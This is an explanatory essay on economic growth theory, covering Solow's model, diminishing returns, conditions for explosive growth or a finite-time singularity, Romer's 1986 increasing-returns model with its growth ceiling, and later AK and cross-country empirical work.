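# Diminishing returns, endogenous growth and why economists resisted models of explosive technological growth

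## How growth is modelled, and why diminishing returns slow it

Growth theory studies why a country's output per person rises over decades and what sets the pace. Its models describe a whole economy with a few equations, one for how much the economy produces and one or two for how its machines, workforce and technology change over time. In the standard versions, growth settles to a steady yearly rate. Since the 1980s, though, economists have also had models in which each technological advance speeds up the next. Most growth economists rejected those models or altered them to remove the acceleration. The argument has revived now that AI may take over some of the work of research.

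People in this debate often confuse three claims. The weakest is unbounded growth, which means that output eventually passes any given level. Steady growth of 1% a year is enough for this. A stronger claim is explosive growth, in which the yearly growth rate itself keeps rising without limit, though some writers use the term for growth above a threshold, such as 30% a year. The strongest is a finite-time singularity, in which output in the model reaches infinity at a definite date. Explosive growth does not imply a singularity, because the growth rate can rise without limit while output remains finite at every date.

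### Output, capital and technology

Most growth models start from a production function, an equation linking what an economy produces to what it puts in:

Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

Y is a year's output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour, and A is the level of technology, meaning anything that lets the same workers get more out of the same machines. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and in competitive markets it equals the share of national income that goes to capital owners. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) uses a capital share of 33%, so one third is a reasonable value for α. Nobody can observe A directly, so statisticians divide output by the combined quantity of capital and labour, K^α L^(1−α), and call the result total factor productivity (TFP). In this equation TFP equals A^(1−α), so it rises whenever technology does.

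Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. Doubling capital alone, with α at one third, multiplies output by 2^(1/3), a rise of about 26%. If the economy starts with one unit of capital and an output of 1, a second unit of capital adds 0.26. Going from two units to four adds 0.33, or 0.16 per unit. Going from four to eight adds 0.41, or 0.10 per unit, so doubling the original output takes eight times the capital.

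An input has diminishing returns when each further unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed, adds less to output than the unit before. A farmer's first tractor raises output a lot, but a second adds little if nobody is free to drive it. Returns to scale instead describe how output changes when all inputs rise together, so an economy can have constant or even increasing returns to scale and still have diminishing returns to capital.

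### Solow's model

In the 1940s the usual account of growth came from Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, who assumed that production needs capital and labour in fixed proportions. Steady growth then required the saving rate to equal the ratio of capital to output multiplied by the growth rate of the effective labour force. These three numbers are determined independently, so they could fit only by luck, and an economy that missed would face steadily worsening unemployment or labour shortages. The model also implied that a country with spare labour could double its growth rate simply by doubling its saving rate. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalled that both conclusions had seemed wrong to him, the first because real economies mostly keep growing, with interruptions.

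In 1956 Robert Solow, in *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth*, kept the rest of the Harrod-Domar set-up and dropped the fixed proportions. Firms in this model can substitute capital for labour, with diminishing returns. Households save a constant fraction s of output, and all of it becomes new capital, so dK/dt = sY. (Output here is net of the cost of replacing worn-out machines.) The labour force grows at a constant rate n. Leave technology constant for the moment, with A = 1, and write x for capital per worker, K/L. With the production function above, the whole model comes down to one equation:

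dx/dt = s x^α − n x

The first term is the new capital that saving provides for each worker. The second is the capital needed to give new workers as much as everyone else has. When workers have few machines, each machine is very productive, so saving provides more capital than the new workers need, and x rises. As x rises, the capital needed for new workers rises in proportion, but output and saving rise less than proportionally. Eventually the two terms are equal, at x = (s/n)^(1/(1−α)). An economy that starts above this point falls back to it. From then on capital, labour and output all grow at the rate n, and income per worker does not grow.

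Now let technology improve at a constant rate g. The same reasoning applies to capital per unit of AL, and in the long run income per worker is

Y/L = A (s/(n + g))^(α/(1−α))

The saving rate appears only inside the bracket, which is constant, so it sets the level of the income path. A is the only term on the right-hand side that keeps growing.

A higher saving rate raises growth only temporarily. In an economy where the labour force grows at 1% a year, technology grows at 2% and the saving rate is 12%, capital settles at four times yearly output and income per worker grows at 2%. If the saving rate doubles to 24%, capital growth immediately rises from 3% to 6% a year, and growth in income per worker from 2% to 3%. But additional capital raises output by less and less, so growth in income per worker falls to 2.3% after 35 years, 2.1% after 70 years, and eventually 2% again. The country ends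 up permanently about 41% richer than it would otherwise have been. Solow (1994), in *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, described this as a shift in the level of the trend path without any change in its slope. The result requires diminishing returns to capital but, as he also pointed out, not constant returns to scale.

It also needs returns to diminish far enough, a condition textbook summaries tend to leave out. One of Solow's own examples in 1956 was the production function Y = (a√K + √L)², where a is a constant. Each further unit of capital adds less than the one before, but never less than a². If s × a² is greater than n, capital per worker and income per worker rise for ever without any technical progress, and a higher saving rate does raise the long-run growth rate. So diminishing returns do not by themselves rule out unbounded growth. In this example, they pull the growth rate down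 towards a floor. In the Cobb-Douglas production function, which has exponents α and 1 − α, the return to additional capital falls towards zero.

That leaves technology, and the historical estimates suggested it mattered a great deal. US output per hour of work doubled between 1909 and 1949. In 1957 Solow estimated that more capital per hour accounted for one-eighth of that growth, leaving a remainder of seven-eighths. In his Nobel lecture, Solow cited this alongside later estimates by Edward Denison, who divided the remainder into parts. Denison attributed 64% of the growth in output per person employed from 1929 to 1982 to the advance of knowledge and 30% to better education. A remainder includes whatever the statistician failed to measure, so these figures give little more than orders of magnitude. Still, the contribution of capital accumulation is small in both sets of estimates.

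Solow's model does not explain where technical progress comes from. The rate of progress, g, is exogenous, meaning that it is set outside the model. Critics complained that the theory "leaves the main factor in economic growth unexplained", and Solow granted in 1994 that there was some truth in this. He added that nobody had ever doubted that firms do research in the hope of profit, but it was hard to say anything useful about this in an equation.

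### When technology feeds on itself

The simplest equation of that kind makes the speed of technical progress depend on the level of technology already reached:

dA/dt = k A^r

Here k is a constant, and r measures how strongly existing technology helps produce new technology. Doubling A multiplies the yearly advance by 2^r. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k A^(r−1), which falls as A increases if r is less than 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and rises if r is greater than 1.

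When r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. A still grows without limit, but more slowly than any exponential. Solow's equation for capital is an example of this case. With labour and technology fixed, dK/dt is proportional to K^α, so r equals α, which is one third. When r equals 1, the growth rate stays at k and A grows exponentially. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A, which makes A rise faster still, and growth becomes explosive.

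How fast it runs away is easy to work out. Start with A = 1, k = 0.02 and r = 1.5, so that growth begins at 2% a year. The equation is dA/dt = 0.02 A^1.5, and its solution is

A(t) = 1/(1 − 0.01t)²

After 50 years the bracket has shrunk to 0.5 and A is 4. After 90 years it is 0.1 and A is 100. At 100 years the bracket reaches zero and A is infinite. Starting from A = 1, this singularity occurs after 1/((r − 1)k) years, so its date is very sensitive to r. With the same k, it occurs in year 50 if r is 2, year 500 if r is 1.1, and year 5,000 if r is 1.01.

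When dA/dt is a power of A, growth that keeps accelerating ends in a singularity, meaning that A reaches infinity in finite time, but this is not true of every growth equation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the counterexample dA/dt = A log A. The time A takes to reach infinity is the sum of the times it spends on each small step, which is the integral of 1/(dA/dt) over all values of A from the starting point upwards. There is a singularity if this total is finite, as it is when dA/dt = A^1.5. When dA/dt = A log A, the total is infinite, so A is finite on every date even though its growth rate rises without limit.

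The table compares the four cases, each starting from A = 1 and a growth rate of 2% a year. The third row uses the equation dA/dt = 0.02 A (1 + log A), which is Ord's example adjusted to start at the same rate as the others.

| Equation | A after 50 years | A after 90 years | A after 99 years | Growth rate in year 99 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 1% | none |
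| r = 1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 2% | none |
| A (1 + log A) | 5.6 | 156 | 514 | 14% | none |
| r = 1.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 | 200% | year 100 |

For most of the century, the level of technology is higher under the equation without a singularity than under the one with it. Someone in year 90 who looked only at its level so far could easily guess wrong about which economy's technology would become infinite.

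Aghion, Jones and Jones use the same distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound while output stays finite. In their Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Their example of Type I is an economy in which output is proportional to capital, Y = AK, and A improves at a steady rate. Capital accumulation alone then makes output grow at a rate proportional to A, so the growth rate keeps rising.

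In a model with a singularity, output becomes infinite at a particular date. Nobody expects this of an actual economy, so the model must stop being true before then. The open question is how far growth would go before that happened.

### Balanced growth

Economists had a more specific reason for avoiding equations with r above 1. In 1957 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote that a satisfactory model of growth must account for certain "remarkable historical constancies" (quoted in Smith, 2019). Kaldor (1961), in *Capital Accumulation and Economic Growth*, listed the patterns that economists still use. Output per worker grows at a steady rate, and capital per worker also keeps growing. The rate of profit on capital and the ratio of capital to output are steady. So are the shares of income going to wages and profits, at least while the share of output going to investment is constant.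 Later accounts usually omit a sixth item, that growth rates differ a good deal between countries. Kaldor called these "stylized facts" and offered them as a starting point for theory. The 1961 chapter presents no data for them, as Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) point out in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*.

Solow's model fits the list almost perfectly. In the long run output per worker and capital per worker both grow at the rate g, capital stays at s/(n + g) times output, and α fixes the shares of income. Economists call a path on which output, capital and technology each grow at a constant rate a balanced growth path. They wanted models that produce one, which explains some details of the standard equations that otherwise seem arbitrary, such as why A multiplies labour in the production function. With Cobb-Douglas, it makes no real difference which input A multiplies. With other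 production functions that have constant returns to scale, as Trammell and Korinek explain, technical progress that multiplies labour alone lets capital grow as fast as output and keeps the shares of income constant.

When Herrendorf and colleagues wrote, consistency with Kaldor's facts was still "the minimum requirement for a credible model of economic growth". Showing that a model has a balanced growth path is enough to show that it meets this requirement. A balanced path also determines where the model ends up and makes it much easier to solve.

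The facts themselves have held up fairly well. Charles Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, found that US income per person grew by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95% from 1950 to 1994, close enough for a constant trend to fit as a first approximation. For the period after 1947, Herrendorf and colleagues reported the following growth in output per worker, in per cent a year:

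| | 1947–67 | 1967–87 | 1987–2007 | 2007–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |

They also found that labour's share of income had fallen in the United States since 1990, and that capital had risen relative to output in the United Kingdom. The word "constant" therefore overstates the stability of some of these measures. But where growth departed from its trend in these decades, it mostly slowed, so the table gives a modeller no reason to use an equation in which growth accelerates.

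If dA/dt = k A^r, the growth rate of A is k A^(r−1). Balanced growth requires this rate to stay constant, so if A keeps rising, r must be exactly 1. (A research workforce that keeps growing can make up the difference when r is below 1, but the workforce would have to keep shrinking when r is above 1.) An economist who insists on balanced growth therefore rules out every explosive model before looking at any evidence about how inventions lead to further inventions.

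The rule has influenced which models economists accept. In a model of automation by Joseph Zeira, long-run growth is g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of technology and α is the share of tasks that machines do. With g at 1.33%, growth is 2% a year when machines do a third of the tasks and 2.7% when they do half. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* calls the model elegant but counts its rising growth rates and capital share against it, because both conflict with Kaldor's facts.

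The past 150 years of US growth are strong evidence against a powerful feedback over that period, but weak evidence against a mild one. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, puts that growth at roughly 2% a year, which multiplies income per person about twentyfold. A crude test is to let income per person stand in for A and assume that nothing else drove its growth. With r at 1.5, a twentyfold rise in A would have taken the growth rate from 2% to about 9%, which did not happen. With r at 1.1, the rate would have risen from 2% to 2.7%, a change smaller than the swings in US growth since the war. The record is also short. Trammell and Korinek note that over longer stretches of history constant exponential growth looks like a recent anomaly, since growth clearly sped up with the Industrial Revolution.

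Economists call the requirement that r equal exactly 1 a knife-edge condition. Growiec argues in *Beyond the Linearity Critique* that any model with steady exponential growth needs some condition of this kind, which the smallest change in the model's parameters breaks, so needing one is not a modelling mistake. Solow's model meets the condition by assuming that A grows at a constant rate. A model that explains A needs another way to arrive at the exact value, and in 1994 Solow attacked the new growth models for depending on luck to do so. By 2001, in a note added to the Nobel lecture, Solow also doubted whether models should aim for steady exponential growth, suggesting that it might be no more than "a convenient approximation to a segment" of an economy's path.

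Solow opened his 1956 article by saying that every theory rests on assumptions that are not quite true. He wrote that this does no harm unless the conclusions are sensitive to an assumption, in which case the assumption is "crucial" and should be realistic. In *Population and Ideas*, Jones (1998) applied this standard to the exponent of 1. He argued that it is a crucial assumption and that anyone who builds a growth model should give a convincing reason for it.

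## Romer's 1986 model: increasing returns with a ceiling on the growth rate

Growth can speed up only if an economy has some input whose returns do not diminish, and knowledge is the obvious candidate. The idea that increasing returns drive growth is at least as old as Adam Smith's pin factory, yet until the 1980s hardly anyone built it into a formal model in which people plan for the future. Paul Romer did so in 1986 and later blamed the mathematics for the delay. In *Increasing Returns and New Developments in the Theory of Growth* (1989), he wrote that to a large extent "technical issues about modeling drove the substantive conclusions about growth". Romer had his own model to defend, but there were two real technical problems.

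### Why increasing returns were hard to model

One problem is that increasing returns can rule out a competitive equilibrium, in which firms take prices as given and each input earns its marginal product (the extra output from one more unit of it). These payments add up to exactly the value of output under constant returns to scale, but to more than that under increasing returns. If the exponents in a firm's production function sum to 1.2, paying every input its marginal product would cost 120% of the value of what the firm produces.

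Alfred Marshall had suggested a way out in 1890. Suppose a firm's productivity depends partly on what its whole industry knows, which no single firm controls or pays for. Economists call such a benefit an externality. Each firm then has constant returns to the inputs it buys, while the industry has increasing returns. In the 1920s the economist Frank Knight dismissed increasing returns of this kind as an "empty economic box", because nobody could name an industry that had them. Romer thought Knight was at least partly right. Marshall's best candidate was trade knowledge that firms cannot keep secret.

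The other problem arises once people choose how much to save. Solow's households save a fixed fraction of income. In later models they choose the plan that gives the largest value of

∫ U(c) e^(−ρt) dt

where c is consumption at time t, U(c) is the utility it gives, and ρ is the discount rate, at which people mark down the future. The integral covers all future time. If utility is simply proportional to consumption and ρ is 3%, consumption that grows at 2% a year adds up to 100 times its initial yearly rate. At 2.9% it adds up to 1,000 times, and at 3% or more the total is infinite.

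When totals can be infinite, there may be no best plan. Suppose goods put aside grow by 5% a year. Each year of waiting then raises their discounted value by about 2%, so waiting one more year is always better. But a household that always waits never consumes anything, so we cannot use the model to predict how much people save.

How much growth this requirement rules out depends on the utility function. If U is the logarithm of consumption, the total is finite at any constant growth rate, and if U has an upper limit, the total is finite however fast consumption grows. Several papers of the 1970s on saving under increasing returns relied on bounded utility or on a limit to the increasing returns. The requirement therefore restricts which functions a modeller can combine, but it is not evidence about how fast actual economies can grow.

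### Arrow and the other forerunners

In *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962), Arrow set out to replace Solow's exogenous trend in technology, calling the projection of a trend "basically a confession of ignorance". One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by close to 2% a year for 15 years without new investment, apparently because the workers learned from experience. In his model, knowledge is a by-product of investment. The more equipment an industry has installed over its history, the more productive all its firms are. Because this knowledge is public, the increasing returns are external to each firm, and a competitive equilibrium exists.

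Eytan Sheshinski simplified the model in 1967, and Hammond and Rodríguez-Clare (1993), in *On Endogenizing Long-Run Growth*, give the equations. Technology is K^η, where η measures how strongly past investment adds to knowledge. With a Cobb-Douglas production function, output is

Y = K^α (K^η L)^(1−α)

If α is one third and η is one half, the exponents on capital and labour are both two thirds. Doubling both inputs multiplies output by about 2.5, so returns to scale are increasing. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by only about 1.6, so capital has diminishing returns, as it does whenever η is below 1, which Sheshinski assumed. If capital replaces A in the equation dA/dt = k A^r, r is two thirds.

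This is how Arrow and Sheshinski kept lifetime utility finite. Capital cannot drive growth by itself, so the growth of the labour force limits the growth of output. On a balanced growth path output grows at n/(1−η) and income per person at ηn/(1−η), where n is the growth rate of the labour force. If η is one half, income per person grows at the same rate as the labour force. If the labour force is constant, income per person stops growing. As in Solow's model, a higher saving rate has no lasting effect on growth.

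Romer called the link between population growth and income growth "empirically questionable", but it appeared repeatedly in the 1960s. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, finds it in Arrow and Sheshinski and in a 1966 paper by Edmund Phelps on the best amount of research. Jones's own 1995 model revived it. Hirofumi Uzawa avoided the link in 1965 by assuming that people build up skills through education with constant returns, the borderline case r = 1, in which growth is steady.

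The most striking of these papers, Karl Shell's *Toward A Theory of Inventive Activity and Capital Accumulation* (1966), describes an economy that taxes output at a fixed rate to pay for invention and saves a fixed share of the rest. Output is proportional to technology and also rises with capital, while both stocks decay over time. The economy shrinks if it starts with little of either, and "explodes" if it starts with enough. Shell took the mathematics no further, but once the stocks are large, technology and capital rise in proportion to each other, so with a capital share of one third, output rises as capital to the power 4/3. That makes r equal to 4/3, and the explosion ends in a singularity.

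Shell then turned to what a planning board should do in such an economy. A best plan for the explosive case was hard to find with the available tools, so he avoided the mathematical complications by switching to a production function with diminishing returns to technology and capital together. Under the best plan for this new economy, both stocks settle at fixed levels and growth ends. Shell did not regard the explosion as a reason to reject a model, and he remarked in a footnote that stability should not count as essential.

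### Romer's three assumptions

Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, solved both technical problems without giving up increasing returns to knowledge. Population and physical capital are constant in the basic model, so all growth comes from knowledge. Let a be the knowledge of one firm and A the knowledge of all firms together. In Romer's examples the firm's output is

y = a^ν A^γ

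where ν is at most 1 and ν + γ is greater than 1.

The exponent γ represents spillovers. A firm cannot patent its discoveries perfectly or keep them secret forever, so each firm benefits from what the others know. Each firm takes A as given, as in Marshall's solution, which is why a competitive equilibrium can exist. But it also ignores the benefit its own research brings to others, so it does too little research. If ν is 0.9 and γ is 0.3, the firm counts only 0.9/1.2, or three quarters, of what its knowledge is worth to the economy. Romer calculated that a subsidy covering a quarter of research spending would correct this.

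The combined exponent ν + γ gives knowledge an increasing marginal product, so each addition to the economy's knowledge raises output by more than the one before. With the same numbers, if only one firm doubles its knowledge, its output rises by a factor of 1.87, but if all firms double theirs, each firm's output rises by a factor of 2.3. Romer's model differs in this respect from Arrow's, which has increasing returns to capital and labour together but never to capital alone.

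Romer defended the assumption by arguing that if the marginal product of knowledge were falling, then Newton, Darwin and their contemporaries had "mined the richest veins of ideas", and scientists now had to pick through what was left. He evidently expected readers to find this absurd, but many economists now think it is roughly right. Romer's assumption, however, is about how useful knowledge is in making goods, while the mining metaphor is at least as much about how hard new knowledge is to find. Ideas could become harder to find even if each new one were more valuable than the last.

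The remaining assumption concerns research, and the ceiling comes from here. Let z be a firm's research spending divided by its existing stock of knowledge. In the examples, knowledge grows at the rate

g(z) = mz/(m + z)

where m is a constant. (Romer wrote α for m.) Suppose m is 2% a year. If z is 0.02, knowledge grows at 1%. Raising z ninefold, to 0.18, increases this to 1.8%, and raising it to 1.98 gives 1.98%. No amount of spending gets it to 2%.

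Romer gave an example to show that research has diminishing returns at any one time. Spending under 1% of national income a year for 20 years might produce usable fusion power, but no budget could produce it by next year. The example is persuasive about diminishing returns, but it does not establish a ceiling on the growth rate of all knowledge, year after year, however large the economy becomes, because returns can diminish without any ceiling. The table shows what happens under three research equations if the combined exponent is 1.2 and a constant share of output goes to research.

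| Growth rate of knowledge | Returns to research spending | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| z | constant | singularity, after 250 years if growth starts at 2% |
| log(1 + z) | diminishing, no ceiling | growth rate rises without limit, no singularity |
| mz/(m + z) | diminishing, with a ceiling | growth rate of knowledge rises towards m |

With the logarithmic equation, the growth rate of knowledge eventually becomes nearly proportional to log A, as in Ord's counterexample dA/dt = A log A. So Romer's increasing returns in production would lead to explosive growth under either of the other equations.

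Romer called his limit on the growth rate of knowledge a "strong form of diminishing returns" and explained that the model needs diminishing returns in research "to ensure that consumption and utility do not grow too fast". If knowledge can grow no faster than m, output can grow no faster than m(ν + γ) in the long run. By Romer's theorem, a best plan exists if this product is smaller than the discount rate ρ. If m is 2% and ρ is 3%, the condition holds for any combined exponent ν + γ below 1.5. The theorem does not require bounded utility or a limit on the marginal product of knowledge, which was its technical advance over earlier work.

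### How growth approaches the ceiling

Romer's second example shows how growth rises. Utility is simply proportional to consumption, U(c) = c. Write q for the value of one more unit of knowledge to the firm, measured in consumption goods. Firms spend on research until the last unit of goods produces knowledge worth exactly one unit of goods, which means q g′(z) = 1. For the research equation above, g′(z) = m²/(m + z)², so

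z = m(√q − 1)

and, putting this back into g(z),

growth rate of knowledge = m(1 − 1/√q)

If q is 1 or less, research is not worthwhile and knowledge stays constant. When q is above 1, growth depends on how q changes over time. Because knowledge has an increasing marginal product, it becomes more valuable as it accumulates, and in the long run q rises in proportion to A^(ν+γ−1). As q goes to infinity, the growth rate of knowledge approaches m and that of output approaches m(ν + γ).

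If m is 2% and the combined exponent is 1.2, the limit for output growth is 2.4% a year. The discount rate has to be higher than that, and the table uses 3%. It measures time from the point when q is 4, and the dates come from solving the model's equations numerically.

| Year | Value of knowledge, q | Growth of knowledge | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1.0% | 1.20% |
| about 490 | 25 | 1.6% | 1.92% |
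| about 800 | 100 | 1.8% | 2.16% |
| limit | infinite | 2.0% | 2.40% |

The growth rate rises at every date but less than doubles in 800 years. Research spending grows faster than knowledge throughout but more slowly than output, so its share of output eventually shrinks towards zero. Near the ceiling, extra spending barely raises the growth rate. A research subsidy would bring the economy closer to the ceiling sooner but would not raise the ceiling.

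Output in this example grows without bound and its growth rate keeps rising, but growth is not explosive, because the rate never passes 2.4%. Summaries of the literature often omit that the growth rate can keep rising while staying below a ceiling. Jones groups the 1986 model with the "AK" models, in which output is proportional to capital and growth is steady, though he adds that it fits only under a slightly broader interpretation. The AK description suits the end of the path, where growth is practically constant, but it leaves out the earlier rise in the growth rate, which Romer wanted to explain.

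Linear utility is a strong assumption, since it makes an extra pound worth as much to a millionaire as to a pauper. Romer reported similar results for utility functions close enough to linear. His other main example uses logarithmic utility, a more usual choice. He proved that knowledge and consumption both grow without bound in this example, but he found the algebra too difficult to describe their long-run growth rates, so it remains open whether growth speeds up. In 1989 Romer called his case of rising growth "one particular example" and recommended a simpler one by Danyang Xie, later published in *Increasing Returns and Increasing Rates of Growth* (Xie 1991).

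In the linear case, news that knowledge will increase in future raises its value today, so firms do more research immediately. A small disturbance therefore grows over time, whereas in Solow's model it would fade. Romer also treated countries as separate economies of this kind. A larger country, or one with a small head start, always grows faster than the others. The countries' growth rates approach the same limit, but the ratio of the leader's income to the others' keeps rising.

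### The evidence that growth had been speeding up

Romer asked whether anything in the data should make economists prefer a model with diminishing returns and falling growth rates. He began with the country that had the highest productivity in each period, since a country that is behind can grow quickly by copying. He used the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for growth in output per hour of work.

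| Leading country | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 1700–1785 | −0.07% |
| United Kingdom | 1785–1820 | 0.5% |
| United Kingdom | 1820–1890 | 1.4% |
| United States | 1890–1979 | 2.3% |

These are only four numbers, and the early ones are rough. Romer gave a better argument for the general pattern in 1989. At 2.3% a year, output per hour doubles every 30 years. Income per person in 1890 was about one eighth of the modern American level, so projecting the same growth back to 1830 gives about one thirty-second. Romer put the borderline of subsistence at a twentieth to a thirtieth of the modern level. People in the richest countries of 1830 were not starving, so growth before 1890 must have been slower. The argument is hard to dispute, but it proves only that growth was once slower and gives no reason to expect another increase.

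For individual countries, Romer measured growth in income per person, decade by decade where the data allowed, and estimated the probability that growth was faster in the later of two randomly chosen decades. Without a trend, this probability would be 0.5. The p-value is the chance of an estimate at least as high as the observed one if the true probability were 0.5.

| Country | Data from | Estimated probability | p-value |
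|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1865 | 0.81 | 0.002 |
| Italy | 1861 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| France | 1700 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| Denmark | 1818 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| United States | 1800 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| United Kingdom | 1700 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Germany | 1850 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Japan | 1870 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Australia | 1861 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Canada | 1870 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Sweden | 1861 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

All 11 estimates are above 0.5. Five are significant at the 5% level and eight at the 10% level. But the countries shared the same wars, depressions and post-war boom, so the 11 results are not independent tests. The test also picks up any kind of rise in the growth rate, so a country that grew slowly until it industrialised and at a steady 2% afterwards could easily pass.

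The American result supports this. Without the observation for 1800–1839, the estimate falls to 0.63 and the p-value rises to 0.11. With data from 1870 onwards, the estimate is 0.56 and the p-value 0.29, so there is no significant trend. Romer reported this and said it was no surprise that studies of the period since 1870 emphasise constant growth. Jones later tested growth models on data from roughly that period, and the choice of starting date accounts for much of their disagreement. The American evidence for acceleration comes mainly from the shift from an agricultural to an industrial economy.

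Even a clear upward trend in growth rates would not show whether growth has a ceiling, because growth rates rise for a long time in both Romer's model and an explosive one. The two differ only in what happens later. Romer gave no value for m, so the model did not predict where growth would level off. By 1989 he had noted that the United States had not kept up 2.3% growth after 1970, though Japan and Western Europe had grown faster still.

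Romer's more direct evidence for increasing returns came from growth accounting. John Kendrick had tried to measure every input to American production from 1929 to 1969, including education and research. Output still grew 1.06 to 1.30 times as fast as the inputs, depending on the sector and the level of aggregation. If accurate, these measurements would suggest increasing returns, but Romer warned that they were very uncertain and claimed only that the data gave no basis for ruling increasing returns out.

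Romer also questioned the belief that poor countries catch up with rich ones, as diminishing returns to capital would suggest. Erich Streissler had measured the spread of incomes across countries from 1950 to 1974. The spread had clearly narrowed among countries that were rich in 1974, but not among those that were already fairly well off in 1950. Choosing countries by their later success produces convergence almost automatically, because the 1974 group includes Japan, which had caught up, and omits Argentina, Chile and Venezuela, which had not.

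In 1989 Romer thought these comparisons between countries were the stronger part of the case. He conceded that the trend in growth rates was "easy enough to assume away", for instance by crediting better laws and institutions, which might have raised growth even with constant or falling returns. Income gaps are harder to explain. Suppose all countries have the same technology and capital's share of income is a quarter. A country with a tenth of American income per person would then have one ten-thousandth of the capital per worker, and an extra unit of capital there would yield 1,000 times as much. Investors do not see such returns. Increasing returns resolve this puzzle, but so does the simpler assumption that poor countries use worse technology, though that would also need explaining.

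Romer also came to see a fault in how the 1986 model handled knowledge. To keep the mathematics manageable, the model uses a single stock that can stand for knowledge and physical capital combined in fixed proportions. Romer concedes in the later paper that this ties the two "too tightly together". A firm can own a machine and charge for its use, whereas every firm can use the same discovery at once. Romer's 1990 model treats ideas separately from physical capital and explains how people get paid for producing them.

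## Research-based growth models, 1987–1992

The first models to follow Romer's 1986 paper were the simpler AK models, named after the equation

Y = AK

Here A is constant, and K is capital, including people's skills as well as machines. Each extra unit of K adds the same amount to output. If households save a fraction s of output (net of wear and tear, as before), then dK/dt = sAK, so capital and output both grow at the rate sA. This is the borderline case r = 1, in which growth neither slows down nor speeds up.

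The economy in the earlier example saves 12% of its output and has capital worth four times yearly output, so A is one quarter and output grows by 3% a year. If the saving rate doubles to 24%, growth rises to 6%. In Solow's model growth would then drift back to 3%, but in the AK model it stays at 6%. After 70 years output is about eight times what it would have been at the old saving rate, and the gap is still widening.

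### Skills and broad capital

Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), put skills at the centre. A worker with skill h spends a fraction u of the working day producing goods and the rest learning, and

dh/dt = δh(1 − u)

If δ is 5% and people spend 40% of their time learning, skill grows by 2% a year, however skilled they already are. Growth in Lucas's model comes from this skill equation, though the model also contains physical capital and so is not literally Y = AK. He showed that if the exponent on h were below 1, growth would gradually fall to zero however much time people spent learning.

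People learn fast when young, then slowly, then hardly at all, which seems to contradict Lucas's assumption of constant returns to learning. Lucas replied that people may stop learning because they have fewer years left to use a new skill, and cited work by Sherwin Rosen showing that constant returns fit the data on individual earnings. But people's skills are lost when they die, so for growth to continue, each generation has to start from a level proportional to what its elders reached. Lucas had to assume this. Romer remarked in 1989 that skill that passes from one generation to the next without limit sounds more like scientific knowledge than schooling.

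Rebelo (1990), in *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth*, wanted to explain why countries' growth rates differ so much, and thought taxes might be part of the answer. When households choose how much to save, growth in the AK model is

g = (R − ρ)/σ

where R is the return on investment after tax, ρ is the discount rate, and σ measures how strongly households prefer even consumption over time. With ρ at 3%, σ at 2 and R at 7%, growth is 2%. A tax that cuts R to 5% halves growth to 1%, permanently. A tax on consumption lowers the level of consumption but leaves its growth rate alone. In Solow's model neither tax affects growth in the long run.

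Rebelo answered the objection that production needs land, which nobody can accumulate. He argued that growth can continue as long as there is a "core" of capital goods that people can make without using land, directly or indirectly, even if other goods need it.

Rebelo contrasted these models with Romer's emphasis on "accelerating growth" and saw their steady growth as an advantage, because it agrees with Kaldor's facts. But if the return to accumulation never changes, the models cannot by themselves explain why growth was so much slower before the nineteenth century. Romer added that they cannot explain why so many people want to move to the United States. If a poor country had a tenth as much capital and skill per person as the United States, constant returns would imply that its typical worker still earned a tenth of the American wage after moving there.

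### The cross-country evidence

The best-known test came from Mankiw, Romer and Weil (1992), in *A Contribution to the Empirics of Economic Growth*. (This Romer is David, not Paul.) They added human capital, H, to Solow's production function:

Y = K^α H^β (AL)^(1−α−β)

The test estimates α + β. If the sum equals 1, the two kinds of capital together have constant returns, and investment can drive growth for ever. If it is less than 1, Solow's conclusions hold.

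Economists can estimate α + β from income levels. In the long run, a 1% rise in the share of output invested in machines raises income per person by α/(1 − α − β) per cent. That is 1% if both exponents are one third, and it becomes very large as their sum approaches 1. Mankiw and colleagues therefore compared income per working-age person in 1985 with average investment, population growth and schooling from 1960 to 1985. Their largest sample had 98 countries and left out the main oil producers. A second, of 75, also left out very small countries and those with poor data, and a third had 22 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

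Without schooling, the estimates went wrong in an interesting way. Investment and population growth explained 59% of the variation in income in the 75-country sample, but only if capital's exponent was also 0.59, when its share of income is about one third. Holding the exponent at one third cut the explained variation to 28%. Adding schooling removed the conflict:

| | 98 countries | 75 countries | 22 OECD countries |
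|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent on physical capital, α | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Exponent on human capital, β | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Variation in income explained | 78% | 77% | 28% |
| Share of the gap closed each year | 1.4% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

In the two larger samples, the exponents add up to about 0.6, well below 1, with a standard error of 0.03 to 0.05 on each exponent. With technology and labour fixed, growth from broad capital alone would slow down, as in the equation with r = 0.6.

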